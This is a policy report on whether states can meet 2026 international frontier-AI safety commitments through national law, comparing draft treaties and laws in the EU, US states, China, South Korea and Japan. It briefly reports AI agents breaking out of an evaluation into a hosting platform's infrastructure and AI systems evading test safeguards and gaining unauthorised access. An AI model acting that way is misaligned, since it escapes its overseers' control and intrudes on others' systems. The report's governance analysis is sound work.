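# Meeting international AI safety commitments through national rules without joining the treaty

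## International AI commitments and the states outside them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, work through scientific problems and increasingly act online without a person directing each step. Since 2023 governments have tried to agree on how to manage the dangers of these models. They have produced declarations, a set of company pledges, one human-rights treaty that covers AI in general and, in July 2026, the founding agreement of a new organisation in Shanghai. Some states stay outside much of this. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, does so on principle. Its president accepts that the technology needs careful handling but rejects international regulation as the way to handle it. Whether a state can meet the same commitments through its own rules depends on what the commitments are, how much of them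 one state can fulfil alone, and whether other states can verify that it has done so.

"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers usually identify frontier models by a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold is clear, but it goes out of date as frontier models advance unless it is amended.

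### Treaties and political commitments

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and bodies such as the EU, that creates legal obligations for those who consent to it. A government usually consents in two steps. It first signs the treaty to show that it intends to join, and later ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament, to take on the obligations. Most treaties with many members enter into force, or take legal effect, only after a minimum number of ratifications. A party is a state that has consented to a treaty that is in force for it. Every other state is a non-party, including one that signed but never ratified.

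A political commitment is an announcement by leaders or firms of what they mean to do. It creates no legal obligation, and the only consequence of breaking it is embarrassment. The usual example in this field is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States, China and India all joined. According to the UK government at the time, the countries at its summit agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit in 2024, the UK government and South Korea secured pledges from 16 companies, including some from China and the UAE, and leading developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. That promise to stop demands far more than most treaties do, but it has no legal force. The agreements of 2026 are hard to understand without separating how much a text demands from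 how firmly it binds.

### The Council of Europe Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the only AI treaty to have reached ratification. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the convention listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China or India.

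The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Under its final clauses, the Convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if enough signatories had ratified in November 2026, the Convention could not have entered into force before February 2027. For now it has no parties in the strict sense, and the United States, which signed on the first day under the previous administration, is in the same legal position as Norway or Switzerland.

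The Convention is also a poor fit for frontier models. Its drafters wrote it for AI systems in general, and its central duties concern public authorities and the firms that act for them. For other private companies, each state can either apply the Convention's obligations directly, as Norway has declared that it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion is awkward because the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened in testing. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke out of an evaluation and into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes several such cases, all from before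 the systems reached customers. Lawyers could disagree about whether a break-in of that sort interferes with human rights.

In a declaration attached to its ratification, the EU undertook to apply the Convention to private companies through its AI Act, a regulation it had adopted in 2024 for its own reasons. A developer selling in Europe therefore faces the same rules whether or not the Convention ever takes effect. States carry out most treaties through domestic law, but a treaty also gives the other parties a legal claim to its performance. A government outside the treaty that says it meets the commitments through its own rules is therefore describing what members also do, but it has no legal obligation to other states to do so.

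### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The headquarters will be in Shanghai.

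An agreement of this type can bind its members, but typically only on how they run and fund the organisation. The Chinese government says the aim is to promote cooperation and global governance in AI, and AsiaOne reported no testing duties, thresholds or limits on models among the terms. The organisation may write such rules later, but based on what its founders have announced, a state does not avoid any safety obligation by staying out.

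### The September Call and the November declaration

Two texts from the autumn of 2026 do deal with frontier models directly. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the first on 21 September. The full text and the names are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories point to recent cases of AI systems evading test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, and they make three requests:

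- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

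Verification here means how other states check that a commitment is being kept. The requests are cautiously worded. The leaders address mandatory testing to companies, which leaves open who would make it mandatory, and they ask UN members only to "explore" the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds. According to the Greek news site InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb prefers a body under the UN modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown.

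Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the Call at its launch, as the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) confirms, though newspapers have given the number of countries as 20, 21 and 22. Two of the leaders were Finnish, and one was Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Call remains open to others. On 28 October, Stubb and Støre issued a joint statement on following it up, which is listed on the Norwegian government's *Office of the Prime Minister* page.

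The sharpest criticism came from campaigners who want more regulation. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, published by cash.ch, reports his view that the EU and the American government could act today by enforcing existing European law and existing laws against computer attacks, with prison terms and fines in the billions. His argument for national rules is hard to dismiss on speed, but it works only where a government can reach the developer and is willing to enforce the law.

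President Emmanuel Macron of France, which had not signed the September Call, gathered a partly different group on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. Global News also counted Japan among the initial endorsers, and the list was still open. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and they accept a principle of accountability for everyone involved in AI. According to Global News, they also promise more information sharing and early warning of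 serious incidents.

In the declaration's section on accountability, the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which is the most useful phrase in the declaration for a state that prefers its own rules. It leaves rule-writing to each country, and "recognized" allows one country to accept standards that another has written. But the signatories also state that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. They seem to want national authorities to control the rules and a shared way to compare the results.

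How much outside checking they want is less settled. The French presidency's English version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as urgent needs. The Canadian version of the same day omits "verification". The omission may be only an editing slip between drafts, but verification is also the issue that most divides the governments that want an international regime from those that do not.

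None of these commitments is legally binding. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

### A question that is still partly conditional

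| Agreement | Does it bind anyone in early December 2026? | Is it about frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Convention (2024) | No; one ratification of the five it needs | No; AI systems in general |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation (July 2026) | At most on how members run the body | Not on its announced aims |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | No | Yes |
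| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | Yes |

No binding treaty on frontier AI was in force in early December 2026, so the question of whether national rules can substitute for membership is partly hypothetical. Governments can currently compare their laws with international declarations on AI and with proposals for a treaty. Any further judgement concerns an agreement that does not exist and has to rely on how non-members have fared in other fields.

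The condition may stay unmet for some time. The UN General Assembly planned an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, as a step towards a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update describes a division of labour in which the UN coordinates while national governments write and enforce the obligations. The UN's earlier work on cyber security suggests that progress could be slow. According to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser, a UN expert group on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour. A permanent UN body now continues that work, which is still non-binding.

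### Who stays outside, and why

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories of the Call on 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). Their absence is weak evidence of their policies, since France launched its own declaration seven weeks later. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined Macron's meeting and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (UK government, 2026, *PM call with President Macron of France*), though Britain is not on the Canadian list of signatories either. A government can evidently want to cooperate and still want to keep its own system. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, argued after the same meeting for closer technical exchange on risk assessment and added that states could take different approaches to monitoring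 models, Libnanews reported.

The American refusal goes further. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express. Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", and extended the refusal to anything that would "control and stifle" the technology (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). His stated worry is that international governance would hold America back in its race with China. He also told the leaders that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful in managing those". At home, the administration relies on a voluntary White House Accord with the large developers, and officials and companies met on 3 December to discuss implementing it, according to CNA's *US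 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed the Call because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards will need international cooperation. He wrote this in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Trump and Wong could both be right, since international rules can have drawbacks even if national rules don't reach far enough. If so, the American position holds up only to the extent that American rules can contain harms that start elsewhere and reassure other countries about harms that start in America. Some American companies did not follow their government, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call.

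China's position is less clearly a refusal. It did not sign the Call, but it proposed and hosts the Shanghai organisation, and it has agreed with Washington on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Indian Express column describes tight regulation at home, including registries of algorithms, rules for generative AI and compulsory labels on synthetic content. It also describes a foreign policy that favours UN-centred governance and treats AI as part of the right to development. On that account, the Chinese government objects mainly to international institutions that others have designed. The columnist therefore warns that a regime without China would be a Western club, and that China could respond with a rival bloc of standards. Chinese models whose weights anyone can download already run in applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers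 do not apply to them.

India did not join the Call either, and the column reports no official reason. The column recommends that the government join any open framework, accept oversight only in return for fair access to computing power and models, and seek a seat wherever states share incident reports, since harms that begin abroad will reach Indian markets. This is one adviser's view, not government policy. In this view, India's interest differs from those of the United States and China because it is a large country with more to gain from access to frontier models than from the freedom to build them unsupervised.

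## What a frontier-AI agreement demands and which parts a state can do alone

The declarations of 2026 are too general to show what a binding agreement on frontier AI would require. Researchers have written more detailed proposals, and three of them differ enough to be useful together.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects AI companies to build superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of draft treaty text. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. The drafters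 call their numbers guesses and admit that governments currently lack the will to adopt such a treaty.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is milder because it would let developers go on building models above a compute threshold as long as AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, found the risk acceptable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and condensed them into a list of provisions for the treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed four institutions that could grow out of existing rules: national regulation of very large training runs, an International AI Agency to set and check standards, a Secure Chips Agreement to keep the best chips from states that fail those standards, and a joint development project led by the United States and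 its allies.

The proposals disagree widely about which models to cover. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, bans further training of existing models above 10^23, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Belfield uses 10^26, the figure in California's SB 53. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to the safety institutes, after finding figures from 10^21 to 10^25 in other proposals. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 x 10^25 operations by Belfield's estimate, which is twenty times the MIRI limit and a fifth of Belfield's threshold. If a government claims its laws match "an international agreement" without naming it, readers therefore can't tell which models those laws cover.

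### Five kinds of duty

Despite these differences, the duties fall into five kinds. A state can fulfil a duty alone if it can complete the required act without action by another state.

| Kind of duty | Example | Can national law perform it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers | Companies report large training runs before starting them | Fully in most cases, for developers within the state's reach |
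| Limits on the state's own AI projects | The military trains no model above the threshold | Fully |
| Openness to inspection and exchange of data | Foreign inspectors enter a suspected site within 24 hours | Partly |
| Controls on trade with other states | No chip exports to states outside the system | Partly |
| Joint decisions | Parties lower the threshold for everyone | Not at all |

An act can pass this test without achieving its purpose. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Even a joint American and Chinese pause might last only a couple of years before another country reached the same point.

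### Rules for developers

Much of each proposal concerns companies. Belfield would first require a developer to notify its government before a very large training run, then to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to wait for approval. Governments would also set security standards against theft of the model, audit the largest data centres for undeclared runs, and have independent testers examine each model before release. Scholefield and colleagues want audits of the model and of the developer's information security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and report how much computation they use. The MIRI draft goes further and restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

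A state can do nearly all of this through ordinary legislation. A parliament can require a licence, create an inspectorate and punish companies that don't comply, and the EU AI Act already imposes some of these duties. Treaty members would pass similar laws. Scher and colleagues cite the example of the United States, which passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms.

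A national law is not enough in two cases. The first is foreign models. A government can bar one from its market but may be unable to test it properly. The most thorough evaluations require access to a model's inner workings and staff with security clearance, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety institutes may get that access only for models developed in their own jurisdiction. For other models, they would depend on another institute's results and on an agreement to accept them.

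The other exception appears only in the MIRI draft, which requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10^22 operations. Either side can refuse. A national law could use the state's own inspectors instead, but then each government would judge its own companies, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

### Limits on the state's own projects

Governments may also build frontier models themselves, for their armed forces or intelligence services. Each party to the MIRI draft promises not to conduct banned training runs and to stop companies from conducting them. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. Belfield favours an allied project over separate national ones, which he considers less legitimate and more open to misuse. A state acting alone cannot create a joint project, but it can refrain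 from running a dangerous national one.

A government that sets its own limits on AI can also lift them, perhaps secretly. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted requires a party to give twelve months' notice before it withdraws and, during that year, to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. A national ban on military training runs has no such built-in delay. The legislature can repeal it or, in some countries, the executive can end it with a classified order that no foreign government sees.

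Treaty membership would narrow this gap but not close it. The MIRI draft lets inspectors rely more on automated checks and less on physical access at sites that matter for national security. Members would therefore know least about the facilities of greatest concern, but still more than they could learn from a non-member's laws.

### Openness to inspection and exchange of data

National law starts to fall short when a duty requires outsiders to check compliance. The MIRI draft has the most detailed version of this duty. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must place every cluster of AI chips above a certain size in a declared facility and submit a register of them. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The facilities are subject to continuous monitoring, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof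 cameras, power-use measurements and mechanisms built into the chips.

The size limit is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this limit by calculating how quickly an undeclared cluster could reach the training limits. Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, but two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. The chip limit and the training limits therefore depend on each other. A state that copied only the training limits would have no practical way to catch violators.

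A party with credible information about dangerous activity at a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours and can face up to 20 such inspections a year. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus. As written, this would let either country block an inspection of its own territory, though Scher and colleagues expect both to keep watching each other with satellites and spies.

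The other two proposals demand less at the start. The methods Scholefield and colleagues list include routine and challenge inspections, customs records and remote monitoring of data centres. They suggest that an international institution might run the inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Belfield's agency would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, move on to remote checks, and only later try inspections of the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might look at randomly chosen racks of chips. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, agreed its model inspection terms only in the early 1970s.

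A state acting alone can do the preparatory work. It can compile and publish a register and pass a law giving foreign inspectors a right of entry, but it cannot make them come or make its own officials independent. Exchanging data is even harder, because a government can share its own incident reports and test results but has no right to anyone else's.

Scher and colleagues suggest one route for an outsider willing to accept inspection. Their example is Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips but whose disputed status complicates membership. They propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and admit inspectors under separate arrangements, citing the agreement with the United States and the IAEA under which it opens its nuclear facilities. This is close to what a state with its own rules might want, but even Taiwan would need partners willing to make the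 arrangement.

### Trade controls and the treatment of non-parties

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so the proposals control chip supply to keep development inside the system. Under the MIRI draft, parties would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse to sell AI chips, or equipment for making them, to non-parties. Sales of other advanced chips to non-parties, including chips made with the 28-nanometre process, would need authorisation from the treaty's technical body.

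A government can do its part of this duty by refusing export licences, but it can't stop another country from selling. How much its refusal achieves depends on what its companies make. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. The Netherlands alone could therefore restrict the world's supply more than most countries could together. Belfield notes that even the United States, which began its October 2022 controls largely unilaterally, needs the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

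A country that imports its chips faces the reverse problem, since other states decide whether it gets any. This makes the treatment of non-parties one of the most important parts of each proposal for a state that relies on its own rules:

- In the MIRI draft, only parties may own or operate AI hardware that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised it. Non-parties could still rent computing power in monitored data centres abroad, though Scher and colleagues note that parties could take that away too.
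- Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would stop exports of large quantities of the best chips to states that the system has not found compliant with the agency's safeguards. A state that later complied could apply again.
- Scholefield and colleagues include no clause on non-parties. They say only that the treaty would need the United States and China as members to be effective.

No article in the MIRI draft gives a non-party better treatment for having good national laws. A non-party with strict rules starts from the same presumption of refusal as one with none. Parties may also take what the draft calls "protective actions" against any state where they have credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. These should normally begin with sanctions and similar pressure, but they extend to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues present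 this as self-defence. Strict national rules would help a non-party mainly by making such evidence less likely to exist.

Belfield's scheme leaves more room, but how much is unclear. In some passages, a state qualifies for chips if the system finds it compliant; in others, it must also participate in the agency. The United States, or any other government that refuses to join, could qualify by complying under the first version, but the second requires something close to membership. The proposed International AI Organization would also tie trade to its certification of whole countries.

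### Joint decisions and a threshold that drifts

A state outside the treaty can copy the parties' joint decisions, or announce in advance that it will, but it has no part in making them. Even among parties, the MIRI draft gives this power to very few. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council also rules on violations and can call for sanctions, and each Council member has a veto. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council can also invite them to its discussions, including in an emergency, but the draft gives non-parties no such access.

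Most countries would lose little formal influence by staying out of this treaty, because ordinary members have hardly any. But the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would have the safety institutes set and revise the threshold, so a country with a capable institute would lose real influence by staying out.

Revising the threshold matters because the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as researchers improve algorithms and training data. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that it drops threefold each year. Suppose a non-party copies a threshold of 10^26 operations from a treaty and leaves it in place. After two years a developer could reach the same capability with

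10^26 / 3^2 = 1.1 x 10^25 operations.

The developer could then use a ninth of the computation to train a model as powerful as those the law was meant to catch, without having to report it. Treaty members could agree to lower their threshold to match. A country outside the treaty would have to adopt a number that other governments had chosen or keep its old threshold. If it kept the old one, training runs between 1.1 x 10^25 and 10^26 operations would be regulated in treaty states but not in its territory. Companies might move there, and the country could become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

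A state outside the treaty would not necessarily be slower to update its rules than the treaty's members. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want revisions every couple of months, while one draft treaty reviewed in the same paper has its parties meet at least once a year. Few parliaments could legislate at either pace, but they can delegate revisions to an agency, as the EU did when it gave its AI Office a role in revising the AI Act's threshold. A national agency with the power to make revisions could act within weeks, without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

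Choosing the number would be harder for the agency. Estimates of how fast the computation needed falls each year are very uncertain, and small differences compound. If it only halved each year, the equivalent of 10^26 after two years would be 2.5 x 10^25, but with a fivefold yearly fall it would be 4 x 10^24. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of normal progress. The technical body they propose would therefore test models from monitored training runs to see what each amount of computation can now produce. A state outside the treaty could run such tests on its own developers' models, but it would have no right to the results for models developed elsewhere.

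Governments might disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. It has to fall to keep catching systems at a fixed level of danger, but Belfield expects it to rise so that it continues to cover only a few of the largest systems. He thinks training runs of 2 x 10^29 operations are possible by 2030. A country that kept its copied figure of 10^26 could end up with a rule too loose for a treaty with a falling threshold and stricter than a treaty with a rising one requires.

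## National rules on frontier AI and what they cover

The draft treaties and the national laws share four aims: developers should assess the risks of their models, have outsiders test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. South Korea's law covers models above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. The laws differ much more in what a developer must do, who checks the work and what the penalties are for a breach.

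### The European Union as a benchmark

The EU's AI Act requires more of frontier developers than any other law now in force. This report uses it as a benchmark, not as an example of national rules replacing treaty membership, because the EU does join international agreements.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025 to any provider that puts one on the EU market. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model above its compute threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's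 AI Office. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Two of these duties are less strict than they appear. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that a provider can do the testing without a third party, and that the duty to report incidents "without undue delay" sets no deadline. The AI Office can partly compensate, since it may evaluate a model itself and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

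The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Its safety chapter lists the risks to consider, including major accidents, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also sets staged deadlines for incident reports. Signatories commit to independent evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

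Companies choose whether to sign the code. A signatory can point to it as evidence of compliance with the Act, but only a harmonised European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. In August 2026, no such standard existed for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for everyone. The code therefore binds only the companies that signed it, although it contains the most detailed rules for model developers that Schwab and colleagues found.

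### Three American states

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so its binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first state law aimed at frontier developers. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and secure their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

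California's SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and decide which risks are unacceptable, but the developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. In effect, the law makes the kind of promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024 legally binding, but doesn't let the state require a stronger one.

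New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations will carry penalties of up to $3 million. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By July, Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had listed it among the state laws her federal bill would displace. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws.

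### China, South Korea and Japan

China's main binding text is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The penalties come from China's laws on cybersecurity and data, and regulators can order a company to suspend a service.

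The assessment deals mainly with unlawful content, training data and discrimination. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory's most capable internal system falls outside them until release. The research exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention leaves the same gap. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control, but only as guidance. Network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents, often within hours, but a model that deceived its developer without breaching a network might not trigger that duty.

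South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European approach. Schwab and colleagues call South Korea the only jurisdiction in their sample, apart from the EU, to have chosen on its own initiative to legislate binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers must assess and manage risks only if the model meets three criteria: it reaches the compute threshold, it is state of the art, and its effects could be sufficiently severe. A model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations would carry systemic risk in the EU's terms but fall outside the Korean category.

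The maximum fine under the Korean Act is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. Neither the Act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Only financial companies have one, under voluntary guidelines from their supervisor. A draft notice for operators above the threshold was out for consultation in August 2026 and may close part of this gap.

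Japan has no binding rules for frontier developers. In its AI Promotion Act of 2025, it asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. The strongest demands are in a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which requires suppliers to test a system before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, Japanese officials can apply more pressure than is apparent from the statutes, but a foreign government would still find it hard to rely on an obligation that isn't written into law.

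### The White House Accord

In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about cyberattacks, the US administration discussed requiring companies to get clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the idea to the review of new medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The executive order that Donald Trump signed shortly before 4 June set up voluntary reviews instead, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

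US officials met the largest developers in early August to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the government was not publishing the rulebook. Keeping it private is awkward for a country that offers its own rules in place of international ones, because other governments can't assess rules they haven't seen.

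Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public one-page document, on 29 September. In it, the companies state that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits, including an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no penalties.

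Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* makes the most precise criticism of the Accord. Its author used to negotiate agreements for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, and the law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Commitments worded with "believe" or "should" are useless by that standard, because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The Accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards and best practices. The article also finds the Accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

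Even so, if the six companies did hire external auditors and publish the results, as the Accord proposes, they would go beyond what SB 53, California's binding law, requires. But a company could drop its auditor the following year without breaking any law.

The table compares the rules by aim. It omits Illinois's SB 315, which Trahan's office groups with the other two state laws.

| Rules | Force and start | Risk assessment | Independent testing | Security | Incident reporting |
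|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, August 2025 | Mandatory | Optional for the developer; the AI Office may test | Mandatory | Mandatory, no fixed deadline |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories only, 2025 | Detailed procedure | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Detailed measures | Staged deadlines |
| California SB 53 | Binding, January 2026 | Company's own published framework | Disclosure only | Part of the framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
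| New York RAISE Act | Binding, January 2027 | Company's own published framework | Disclosure only | Part of the framework | 72 hours |
| China's Interim Measures | Binding, August 2023 | Before public release, mainly on content | Regulator's registration process | General cybersecurity law | General cybersecurity rules |
| South Korea's Framework Act | Binding, January 2026 | Mandatory above the threshold | Encouraged | General law | No channel in the Act |
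| Japan's guidance | Not binding | Recommended | For suppliers to government | Recommended | Within government purchasing |
| White House Accord | Not binding, September 2026 | Internal controls, voluntary | External audit, voluntary | No binding duty | No binding duty |

National rules are weakest on independent testing. None of the binding laws requires a developer to submit a frontier model to outside testing for catastrophic risks before release, although the treaty proposals depend on that step more than any other.

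### Federal law and the future of the state rules

A bill in Congress would fill much of this gap. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill came from their 269-page June draft, which they split up because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and have revenue above $50 million, would have to follow a published safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.

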